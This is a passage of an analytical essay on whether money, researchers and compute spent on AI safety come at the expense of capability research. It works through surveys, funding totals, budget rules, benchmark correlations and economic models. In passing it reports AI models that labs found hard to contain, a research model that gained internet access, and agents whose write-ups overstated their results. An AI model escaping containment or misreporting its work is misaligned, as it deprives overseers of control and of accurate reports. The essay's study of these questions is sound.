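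This test is useful for comparing techniques, but it would miss most of what worried Habryka. ChatGPT attracted investment because people liked using it, and a safety technique could make a product more popular without changing its benchmark scores.

Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, raises a similar question. Its defenders ask critics to name one major capability advance that depended on it. Critics reply that it has shaped how many researchers think about neural networks, which may have helped them in ways nobody can trace to a particular result. Both points can be true, but the evidence that interpretability has sped up AI is still much weaker than the evidence that RLHF has, since RLHF went directly into a product.

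### What alignment researchers think

About 70 percent of alignment researchers in an AE Studio survey disagreed with avoiding work that might advance capabilities, but this doesn't show that they consider such spillovers harmless. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes how AE Studio recruited about 125 people, nearly all through posts on LessWrong. Respondents rated their agreement with each statement on a five-point scale, then predicted how the alignment community as a whole would answer. They overestimated their colleagues' hostility to capability work.

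Berg and colleagues suggest that respondents think capability research is already moving so fast that alignment work adds little to it. They present this as an interpretation, which is close to Christiano's view, and call for more precise follow-up. The statement was also easy to reject because it ruled out any alignment research with "some probability" of advancing capabilities, and almost all useful research has some. A researcher could reject the statement and still oppose a project that was likely to speed up AI a great deal.

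More than 60 percent of respondents also supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. This is consistent with their other answers, because a pause would restrain everyone, not just one researcher who chose to hold back.

*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a version that also covers a survey of effective altruists, notes that two respondents found the questions about capability research unclear. One reader suspected the sample was mostly junior people with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80 percent had funding for their work and about 75 percent had been doing it for more than a year. These figures make the sample more credible, though people who answer a long survey on LessWrong may still differ from those who don't.

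AE Studio worries that taboos against capability work could backfire. Ngo thinks the alignment community was too reluctant to criticise AI companies and powerful people, and that this reluctance let them present capability work as safety work. Ngo sees little difference between OpenAI's RLHF papers and what a far-sighted researcher interested only in capability would have done.

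## Money and researchers for safety and for capabilities

If the same project can count as safety or capability research, as Ngo thinks OpenAI's RLHF papers could, it is hard to say how much a dollar spent on safety takes away from capability. The common argument that every dollar or researcher that goes to safety is one fewer for capability holds only if all four premises from the first section do. Philanthropic money for safety has grown quickly, and most of it would probably never have paid for capability research, but experienced people are much harder to add.

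### Who pays for safety research

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

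Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, including Coefficient Giving. Their giving totals about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. These figures are rough, because Manifund often had to guess from public information, some money appears twice when one funder gives through another, and two of the funders have no figure for 2025.

Governments also pay for safety research. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023, as national institutes in Britain, Canada, Australia and elsewhere entered the field. Philanthropic funding has grown so much since then that it may be ahead again. The same survey counts about $268 million of venture investment in safety startups.

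The biggest gap in these figures is AI companies' own spending on safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses accounts from Anthropic's share filing, but they don't show this spending. They separate compute for paying customers from everything else, so safety is grouped with other research.

Total spending on AI research is also hard to estimate, but one company's compute bill gives a sense of scale. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* cites testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who expected compute to cost the company $50 billion in 2026, three times as much as the year before.

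| | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic funding for AI safety | $0.57 billion | $1.85 billion |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | about $17 billion | $50 billion |
| First row as a percentage of the second | 3.4% | 3.7% |

Safety philanthropy more than tripled, but its ratio to OpenAI's compute hardly changed. The comparison is loose, since some of that compute serves customers and the first row leaves out companies' and governments' safety spending. Still, it shows why one person, looking at the level of funding, can say that much more money is going into safety, while another, looking at something like its share, says that safety is barely keeping up.

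Both rows grew, so the total isn't fixed from one year to the next. Most of the philanthropic money also doesn't come out of capability budgets. Coefficient Giving also funds global health and farm animal welfare, and is expanding both this year. Its spending on safety research has an opportunity cost, but the best alternative use of that money might be malaria nets rather than chips for a training run. Schmidt Sciences may be an exception, because the foundation funds work to accelerate AI capabilities as well as safety research. Some venture investors might also have otherwise backed an ordinary AI company.

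Success in capabilities can increase the money available for safety. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it can give more as the company's value rises. It made no safety grants in 2025, and Manifund expects it to give $250 million in 2026.

The single-source premise is more plausible inside an AI company, where one management divides one budget. Even there, cash may not be what limits safety work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand. It could spend another $100 million on safety this year without cutting anything else. But not all of that cash is spare, because Anthropic has also committed about $800 billion to compute, roughly six times its cash on hand.

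### What a third of the budget would mean

The best-known proposal for safety spending is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Bengio, Hinton and colleagues released in 2023 and published in *Science* in 2024. They estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety, and called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.

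This rule sets safety's share of the budget but not the amount. If S is a company's safety spending and C is everything else in its AI research budget, S must be at least (S + C)/3, or equivalently at least half of C. A company that now spends 5 percent of a $3 billion research budget on safety and the rest on capability could meet this condition in very different ways.

| What the company does | Safety ($m) | Capability ($m) | Total ($m) |
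|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 150 | 2,850 | 3,000 |
| Moves money to safety | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Adds new money for safety | 1,425 | 2,850 | 4,275 |
| Cuts capability alone | 150 | 300 | 450 |
| Triples its budget and splits it by the rule | 3,000 | 6,000 | 9,000 |

Capability spending falls by 30 percent in the second row, stays the same in the third, collapses in the fourth and more than doubles in the last. The last row is plausible, because Bengio and colleagues themselves say that investment in training the most advanced models was tripling every year. A company growing that fast could adopt the rule and still spend far more on capability than before, though $2.55 billion less than if it had kept safety at 5 percent.

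Once a company is at the minimum share, every extra dollar for capability requires another fifty cents for safety. The rule then works like a surcharge on capability research that funds the company's own safety teams. This keeps safety spending from falling behind as the company grows. It protects safety spending less in a downturn, because a company that halves its research budget can halve its safety spending too. A fixed minimum amount would protect safety work in a downturn, but it would shrink as a share of a growing budget.

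Bengio and colleagues describe a third of an AI R&D budget for safety as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". If "comparable" means equal, another third would have to go to work that is neither safety nor capabilities, such as adapting models for particular customers. If it is meant more loosely, the other two-thirds could all go to capabilities, and safety would get half as much.

A company could also comply by relabeling $850 million of its capability research as safety research. Its books would look like the second row of the table, though nobody's work had changed. Bengio and colleagues' list of safety problems is broad enough to make this tempting. It includes robustness, which means behaving reliably in new situations, and they acknowledge that some aspects of robustness improve as models get larger.

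### When capability counts as safety

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tests how well common measures of safety can be distinguished from measures of capability. The paper defines "safetywashing" as presenting capability improvements as safety progress, whether or not anyone intends to mislead.

They took the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability and calculated the single weighted combination that best captured the differences between models. This combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, and they used it to give each model a capabilities score. They then ranked the same models on each safety benchmark and compared the two rankings. The correlation is 100 percent if the more capable model always did better on the safety test and −100 percent if it always did worse.

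| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 77.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding American stereotypes | 28.5% |
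| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

Tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5 percent, so the first five benchmarks in the table track capability at least as closely as ordinary capability tests do. Researchers use GPQA, for example, to study how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do, while Sun and colleagues used it to measure how much ability a model loses in safety training. A higher GPQA score could therefore be reported as progress on safety in one paper and as a lower alignment tax in another.

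A company that judged its safety teams by TruthfulQA could report steady progress just by training larger models. Money budgeted for safety may then still be funding capability research, which is an unwelcome reason to doubt that each dollar spent on safety is one fewer for capabilities.

A high correlation doesn't prove that a given project is capability work, because Ren and colleagues compared different models and a project usually tries to improve one. They give the example of the Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the truth. Across chat models, it had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, because models that know more get better scores. But a team that uses it to compare two ways of adjusting one model's confidence may be measuring calibration quite well. Whether a safety budget is separate from a capabilities budget depends on what the money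 changes, and you can't tell that from a list of benchmarks. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so some of the correlations may have changed.

Sycophancy is one of the benchmarks at the bottom of the table. In Ren and colleagues' sample, more capable models echoed users more, so a company that only made its models more capable would have no reason to expect this problem to go away. Safety money spent on sycophancy is therefore much more likely to pay for something that capability research wouldn't have produced anyway.

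### Paying for safety out of consumption

Arguments about what share of money should go to safety often assume that it must come from AI budgets. The economist Charles Jones instead asks how much a whole society should be willing to pay. US government agencies value preventing one expected death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the average annual US income of about $85,000 per person.

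In Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, a typical person divides income y between consumption c and safety spending x, so that c + x = y. Spending more on safety leaves less to enjoy today but lowers the risk of dying in an AI catastrophe. At the best split, the share of income that goes to safety, s, satisfies this equation:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here δ is the risk of extinction, and η is the percentage by which that risk falls when safety spending rises by 1 percent. The last term, v, is the value of the person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. If that life is worth $10 million and a year's consumption is $56,000, v is about 180. Jones assumes a 1 percent risk and a deliberately low η of 0.01, which gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018. Even with these cautious figures, the person should spend about 1.8 percent of income on safety.

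In the main version of the full model, the best share to spend is larger, at 15.8 percent of national income every year for a decade. When Jones drew the uncertain quantities at random 10 million times, the best share averaged 8.1 percent and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the draws. These figures exclude any benefit to people who haven't been born yet. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of its output to limit Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent.

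The best amount to spend was zero in a third of the draws, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. The main version assumes that spending a full year's national income would remove half of the risk that money can remove. If spending were only a fifth as effective, the best amount would fall from 15.8 percent to zero. Nobody has measured this effectiveness, so the model is better evidence that large sums could be justified than it is for any particular sum.

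In Jones's model, safety spending comes out of consumption, and Jones assumes that AI development goes ahead regardless. Yet Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, introduces the work by saying that averting these risks "requires diverting money from the AI race". By Gilson's figures, 1 percent of US national income is more than $310 billion a year, over six times what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. If the money came from a general tax, people would give up some holidays and restaurant meals, and AI companies would lose only what those people would have spent or invested with them.

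How a government raises money for safety research could bring the tradeoff back. Jones asks whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, should fund this research. The tax would make compute more expensive for companies doing capability research, so part of the money would come from them.

Jones also assumes that money can buy any amount of safety. In practice, spending $310 billion would require hiring people. If the only suitable people already worked on capabilities, capability research would lose staff even if the money came entirely from consumers.

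### Where safety researchers come from

By one estimate, about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 of them did technical research, and the rest did policy and other non-technical work. If a researcher costs $1 million a year including compute, the $850 million moved to safety in the second row of the budget table would pay for 850 researchers at a single company, more than the whole technical safety field had in 2025.

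Published research has grown in the same way. Nine of the 2,701 papers that three leading machine learning conferences accepted in 2019 were about AI safety, according to a count that used a language model to classify them. In 2026, with one of the three conferences still to come, the figure was 999 of 11,979. Safety's share rose from 0.3 to 8.3 percent, while the number of other papers roughly quadrupled. The pie of published papers clearly grew, though some researchers who wrote about safety might otherwise have written about capabilities.

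Training programmes and career grants bring in more people. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, had made 1,276 grants totalling $9.15 million by November 2026, nearly all of them that year. It offers up to $200,000 to people who switch to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. Halcyon Futures, which helps start new organisations, says it has supported 200 career transitions.

Whether these people are a loss to capability research depends on what they would have done otherwise. If a programme trains 100 people, of whom 20 would have gone into capability research, then capability research loses 20 researchers, not 100. If 30 of the 100 later move to capability teams, capability research ends up with 10 more people than without the programme. A headcount of the safety field doesn't distinguish these cases, because it doesn't record where people came from or where they go next.

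The available evidence on where safety researchers come from is mixed. Coefficient Giving recently approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Most of them would presumably have stayed in mathematics otherwise. Coefficient Giving is also looking for founders of new safety organisations, especially people at leading AI companies, some of whom may now be doing capability research.

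Much of the growth in safety papers at conferences seems to come from outside the established safety community. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were linked to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 that could be checked were. Many of the new authors may be academics who moved from a neighbouring topic, which could mean a loss to capability research, but the count doesn't cover what they worked on before.

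Evidence about people moving from safety to capabilities work is mostly anecdotal. People can also make this move without changing jobs. For example, the alignment researchers who worked on WebGPT were helping to build ChatGPT's predecessor, whatever they thought of the project at the time.

### Experienced people are the slow part

More money can attract newcomers to safety research within months, but it can't give them ten years' experience. Suppose that 50 senior researchers can each supervise four trainees a year, which makes 200 places. Doubling the budget doesn't change that number. If a fifth of each year's trainees can supervise others after five years, the number of places stays at 200 for five years, then rises to 360 in the sixth, when the first 40 new supervisors start. In the meantime, teaching takes senior researchers away from their own work, so training more safety researchers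 for the future means doing less safety research now.

More money can also raise pay without adding people. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries to compete for top talent. If the number of qualified people is fixed for now, much of the extra money will go into bidding for them, and some of those hired may come from capability teams. Higher pay may draw more people into the field later. Coefficient Giving seems to have this delay in mind when it says that resources today are worth more than resources in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan.

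Choosing what to fund takes experienced people too. In May 2026, Coefficient Giving advertised for grantmakers in a post titled *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. It said that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that grantmaker, the money would usually go unspent for another year. An extra dollar for safety would then go unspent as well, so it would take nothing from capability research.

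One reader who had made grants for another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted that the shortage was real. He could name five organisations that could each use another $10 million well, and pointed out that his fund hires temporary grantmakers who distribute millions after a month or two of work. Coefficient Giving replied that some of those organisations might want other donors, or might be waiting for someone to review them. It also said that new staff would spend most of their time identifying gaps and recruiting founders to fill them, which takes far longer than judging applications. Recent graduates could do some of the work, but only as many as its experienced managers could supervise.

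Manifund's figures partly support the reader. Coefficient Giving has an estimated 75 staff for $1 billion of AI safety grants, or about $13 million per employee, while a smaller fund expects to give away $40 million with a single employee. The limit therefore depends partly on how carefully a funder wants to check each grant and how many new organisations it wants to create. Coefficient Giving has relaxed the limit by cutting steps from its reviews, and approved Tsimerman's grant 12 days after the first conversation. Less checking is risky because a badly chosen safety grant can end up paying for capabilities work. Another reader brought up Coefficient Giving's early grant to OpenAI, which looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight.

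### AI agents as research staff

AI agents could relieve the shortage of people much faster than training new researchers can. A company can run a thousand copies of a model as soon as it has the compute, though some parts of research still depend on people. The research group Epoch AI tested how well models can do AI research in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). Two models with thousands of dollars to spend on experiments tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, and they already knew of the method.

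Agents that can write code and run experiments are useful even if they can't yet supply the best ideas. Whether they speed up safety or capability research more depends on how much of each kind of work they can do. Suppose a lab has 90 capability researchers and 10 safety researchers, and agents make engineering ten times faster but speed up nothing else. If engineering is 80 percent of capability work, a capability project that took 100 days now takes 28. If engineering is 50 percent of safety work, a safety project that took 100 days now takes 55. The capability researchers now do the work of about 321 people and the safety researchers the work of about 18. Both groups get more done, but safety's share of the total work falls from 10 percent to about 5. If engineering were instead 50 percent of capability work and 80 percent of safety work, safety's share would rise to about 18 percent.

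Capability research probably benefits more from AI agents at the moment, because its results are easier to check. Researchers can test an agent's claim to have made a model better at mathematics by rerunning the test, but checking a claim that a model has no hidden goals may take days of a senior researcher's time, which is already scarce. Safety projects with a clear score, such as building a classifier that blocks more dangerous requests and fewer harmless ones, should benefit about as much as capability work.

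Companies also decide what their agents work on. According to Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's share filing, the company's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it will lose to rivals if the plan fails. If agents work mainly on capabilities, safety's share of research labour will shrink as the total supply grows. Outside researchers can also rent agents if they can pay for the compute.

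### When safety holds up a release

So far safety and capability have mostly been rivals for resources. They become complements when a company can't release a model until it is safe enough. Let V be what the model would earn if released, which depends on capability spending C, and let p be the chance that the company can release it, which depends on safety spending S:

expected income = p(S) × V(C)

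Suppose a finished model would earn $10 billion next year and has a 40 percent chance of passing the safety review required for release. Safety work that raises the chance to 50 percent is worth $1 billion to the company. It also makes capability research more valuable, because an improvement that would add $2 billion to the model's earnings is worth $800 million at a 40 percent chance and $1 billion at 50 percent.

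Leading AI companies may be approaching a point where they need more safety work before they can sell their strongest models. Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed those models could be released safely. According to Axios, both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, in which case more safety work would help the companies earn money from capabilities they had already paid for. Others thought training should stop, and on their view the companies may not be able to afford enough safety work to solve the problem.

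Safety problems can stop training as well as sales. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026. It also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, its strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

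The second pause lasted 11 days, about 3 percent of a year. If better containment would have prevented it, then some of the lost training time resulted from doing too little safety work earlier, and it would be misleading to count all of it as time given up for safety. The no-feedback premise fails here, since safety spending in the spring could have left more time for capability research in the autumn.

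Companies can avoid the link between safety and income by using a model only internally. Axios reported that staff were debating whether to do this with future models. An unreleased model brings in no sales, but it can help its developer build the next one, so capability research keeps much of its value without the safety work that customers would need. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use and before it is released. A strict review would make safety work necessary for internal use too.

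A company that sets its own standard can also pass a review by lowering the standard, which would make safety work less valuable to it. Bengio and colleagues want governments to set the limits on risk, and developers to show that their models stay within them. Under such a rule, unlike under their one-third minimum, the amount a company spent on safety would depend on how hard its model was to make safe. It might need 5 percent of its research budget for one model and 60 percent for the next.

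## Dividing computing power between safety, capabilities and customers

A company that had to put 60 percent of its research into safety would need chips as well as money, and chips take longer to put in place. Compute comes closest to a fixed pie of all the resources that safety and capability research share. Chips are easy to count, most of them can do any of a lab's jobs, and labs order them years before using them. But even when the total is fixed, extra compute for safety need not come from capability research, because labs also use chips to serve customers.

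### Chips ordered years ahead

Gan reports that Anthropic's share filing describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that the company can direct to research, model development, customers or internal use. The filing also says that demand for compute has historically exceeded capacity, so when one team gets a chip, another team usually wanted it too.

Most of this compute comes from long contracts. In *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Forlini (2026) puts the company's commitments at $542 billion to $567 billion. About $417 billion of that is for contracts of one to 20 years that start in 2026 or 2027. Mowshowitz's total of roughly $800 billion may also include two items that Forlini lists separately, deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion and data centre leases worth $125.2 billion. Adding both to Forlini's range gives $788 billion to $813 billion.

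A lab that wants more chips than it ordered has to compete for them. Demand for AI chips still outstrips supply, according to an overview updated on November 18, 2026 and listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic's main suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which need chips for their own AI products. Anthropic warned investors that these companies could put their own needs first.

A lab can still get more chips when they are scarce if it outbids other users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. SpaceX now rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. If a lab rents extra chips for safety research, its capability researchers may lose nothing, but another user, such as a bank or a drug company, may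 go without. When chips are scarce, the world's supply this year is therefore closer to a fixed pie than any one lab's supply is.

Cloud companies run some of the chips that serve a lab's models, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the lab may be unable to move that capacity to research. Long contracts can also leave a lab with more chips than it needs. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic must pay for its compute for years, while its customers can leave at any time. If many left, giving chips to safety research would mean giving up less elsewhere, though capability teams would want the spare chips too.

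### What labs have promised and disclosed

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to use 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to work on aligning superintelligence over the next four years. This was a fixed amount, so it would not grow as OpenAI secured more compute. Suppose a lab had secured 100 units in 2023 and its compute then doubled every year. After four years it would have 1,600 units, and the promised 20 would be 1.25 percent of them.

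The team meant to use the compute may not have received even that much. Jan Leike, who led it with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and said that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI disbanded the team that month. People who knew its work told reporters at the time that it had never received close to 20 percent. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could in principle still give the compute to other alignment researchers.

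Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes that labs report how they allocate compute, how much of their research AI performs, and how well they oversee their AI agents. The main result is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute from July 13 to 20 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026).

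The share filing covers a longer period, but it counts dollars instead of chips. Gan uses it to show that paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. That leaves at least 62 percent in 2025 and 73 percent in early 2026 for everything else, which includes free users and the company's own use of its models as well as research. If all of that 73 percent were research compute, a 6 percent share would put safety at about 4.4 percent of the total. If research were only half of the total, safety would get 3 percent. Both figures are rough because they combine one week of chip use with six months of spending.

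*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the 6 percent figure doesn't measure its whole safety effort. This is fair, since a researcher who studies how a small model represents a concept may need a few chips and a lot of time to think. But it would be more reassuring to know that safety researchers hadn't asked for more compute and been turned down, and the figure doesn't show whether they had.

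### Three shares that sum to one

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built a model in which a lab divides its compute three ways. If x is the share for capability research, s the share for safety research and i the share for customers, then

x + s + i = 1

In the reference case, Gan assumes capability research gets 50 percent of computing power, safety 5 percent and customers 45 percent. Safety therefore gets about 9 percent of the computing power for research (5 of 55 percentage points), which is more than Anthropic's 6 percent.

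The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period. It starts when AI can fully automate coding and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work, which takes 18 months at full speed. The lab's compute doubles every six months. Anthropic's spending on compute grew just as fast, quadrupling in a year to $5.56 billion a quarter by mid-2026.

With growth like this, a constant share is a rapidly growing amount. The table starts with 100 units of compute.

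| Month | Total | Capability (50%) | Safety (5%) | Customers (45%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| 6 | 200 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 12 | 400 | 200 | 20 | 180 |
| 18 | 800 | 400 | 40 | 360 |

By the end, safety has almost as much compute as customers had at the start, even though no one raised its share. But at any given moment, another percentage point for safety still has to come from capability research or customers.

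### Half the research compute, four months' delay

In Gan's model, if the lab halves the share of computing power that goes to capability research, the work finishes 4.1 months late. The delay would be 18 months if halving the share doubled the time the work takes.

Diminishing returns are part of the reason. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of its compute, so half the compute gives 1/√2 of the pace, or about 71 percent. If the lab's compute never grew, the work would take 18 × √2 ≈ 25.5 months, a delay of about 7.5 months.

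Growth shortens the delay further. Compute doubles every six months, so its square root doubles every twelve. The research that a full-speed lab has accumulated by month t is then proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1, which reaches 1.83 at month 18. The slowed lab accumulates research at 71 percent of that rate, so it finishes when

0.71 × (2^(t/12) − 1) = 1.83

This gives t = 22.1 months. The slowed lab catches up quickly because it does the last part of the work with more than eight times the compute it started with.

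Halving the research share frees 25 percentage points of compute. If all of it went to safety, safety's share would rise from 5 percent to 30 percent, with a delay of about four months. The square root is an assumption, but the delay is short largely because total compute is growing. If the pace were instead proportional to compute, the delay would be 5.4 months, still far short of 18 months.

### Who gives up the compute

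Most proposals to give safety more compute assume that capability research will supply it. Gan's main point is that customers could supply it instead.

If the compute for safety comes from customers, capability research keeps its share and new models arrive on schedule, but customers get less service in the meantime. If it comes from capability research, customers keep their share but wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will free up when it finishes. Gan measures both losses by the value of the services that customers lose.

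In the main example, a regulator wants to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible without customers losing more than 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or any stage of capability arriving more than 12 months late. The value of services, like the pace of research, rises with the square root of compute. If customers' share of compute falls from 45 percent to 35.2 percent, they lose 22 percent of their compute but only 11.5 percent of the value, because √(35.2/45) ≈ 0.885. Giving that compute to safety raises its share from 5 percent to 14.8 percent.

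In this case, safety research gets nearly three times as much compute as before and capability research loses none, even though the total is fixed at each moment. The premise that compute for safety must come from capability research fails because the lab also uses its chips to serve customers.

If the regulator wants still more computing power for safety, taking the next unit from capability research reduces risk by 25 percent more than taking it from customers, because slower progress gives safety researchers longer to learn before each more dangerous model arrives. Slower progress also means living longer with the risky models that already exist, but this matters less in the baseline.

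The amount of service lost to achieve that extra reduction in risk depends on how much compute customers can use after the takeoff period. The table shows how much risk each source removes per unit of lost service.

| Customers' share afterwards | Taken from customers | Taken from research | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capability research |

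If customers' share afterwards is 95 percent, they can use all the chips that capability research frees, so they lose a lot with every month of delay. If it is 45 percent, they can't use any of those chips, perhaps because the lab built them into systems that suit training better than serving, and a delay only makes them wait longer for better models. Taking chips from customers and taking them from capability research cause the same loss when customers' share afterwards is 63.5 percent. Taking them from customers causes the smaller loss above that threshold and the larger loss below it.

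### What moves the threshold

The 63.5 percent threshold depends heavily on its assumptions, and each row below changes one of them. A higher threshold makes it more likely that the compute should come from capability research, and a threshold above 100 percent means it should come from there no matter how much compute customers can use.

| Assumption | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% |
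| Capability research starts with 65% | 97.4% |
| Three quarters of safety learning needs no dedicated compute (baseline: half) | 75.2% |
| Nine tenths needs none | 116.0% |
| Customers may lose 34.5% of services (baseline: 11.5%) | 106.5% |
| Value of services rises with the fourth root of compute | 239.9% |
| Value of services rises with the 0.75 power of compute | 42.9% |

These results make sense. A lab that uses most of its chips for capability research barely slows down if it loses a few. If safety researchers learn mainly by studying models already in use, they need time more than chips, and slowing capability research gives them time. And the less compute customers have left, the more losing another unit hurts them. By contrast, changing the length of the takeoff period to 9 or 36 months moves the threshold by less than three points.

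At the baseline budget, if capability research uses more than 64 percent of compute, extra safety compute should come from it, however much compute customers could use. The share of Anthropic's compute going to anything other than paying customers was at least 62 percent in 2025 and at least 73 percent in the first half of 2026. Gan concludes from the 2026 accounts that extra safety compute should come from capability research. This is plausible, but the 73 percent includes free users and internal use, and Gan accepts that the true research share could be below 64 percent.

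The value of services may matter more. Gan cites estimates that customers buy just over 1 percent more AI output when its price falls by 1 percent, compared with about 2 percent more under the square-root assumption. If the lower figure is right, extra compute loses its value to customers much faster than in the baseline, and capability research would be the cheaper source of compute in every case. But the estimates cover only short-run responses, and customers may respond more strongly once they have had time to build products around cheaper AI.

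The model also assumes that the lab's compute grows at the same rate however much it sells, which leaves out the money that customers bring in. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the company's revenue for the same six months as $16.286 billion. If at most 27 percent of the compute spending served paying customers, the company spent at most $2.4 billion on serving them and earned at least $6.70 for each of those dollars. The assumption fails because a lab that took a lot of compute from paying customers would soon have less money for chips.

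Capability research also funds future chips by producing the models that the lab will sell next. Anthropic uses some of its chips for research even though customers want more computing power than it can supply. Gan infers that Anthropic values this research more than the revenue those chips would earn from customers, partly because it wants to stay ahead of rivals. A regulator who also cared about the risk of catastrophe would value the research less.

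### Where the risk figures come from

In Gan's model, the reference shares lead to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI. Giving safety 14.8 percent of compute throughout reduces that chance to 58 percent. Using more of the safety compute early, with the same total loss to customers, reduces it to 51 percent.

These figures are not forecasts. The starting risk of 75 percent comes from an illustrative example by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk to 40 percent, a figure from the same example. With that setting, early spending leaves a risk of 51 percent. It would leave 58 percent if the pause reduced the risk only to 50 percent, and 43 percent if the pause reduced it to 30 percent. With a starting risk of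 25 percent, the constant share leaves a risk of 16 percent and early spending leaves 14 percent.

The comparison between the two ways of spending is more informative than the levels. The best early plan that Gan found gives safety more than a third of all compute at the start, then lowers its share in steps until it is back at 5 percent halfway to the final level of capability. The lab has little compute at the start, so customers lose little, and what safety researchers learn early reduces all the risk that follows.

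But this result also depends on the baseline assumption that safety researchers' share of compute, not the amount, determines how much they learn. In the table of growing compute above, they would therefore learn as much from 5 units in month 0 as from 40 units in month 18. This may be reasonable if larger models need larger experiments, but it seems too pessimistic for research that can use small models. When Gan lets learning increase with the amount of compute, the risk at full speed falls from 75 percent to 59 percent, and one of the reasons for spending early disappears.

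Using compute for safety early also conflicts with Christiano's expectation that most effective safety work will happen when models are close to being dangerous. In Gan's model, shifting compute from early to later safety work could make sense only if safety research became more than three times as productive over the takeoff period. Christiano may well expect an increase of that size, since some of the problems that worry him barely exist in weaker models.

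### Safety work that speeds up capability

So far, Gan has assumed that safety compute does not advance capability. Gan drops this assumption in a separate exercise, where the regulator must set the shares of compute before it knows which of 13 possibilities describes how safety research works. In three of them, a unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability compute does.

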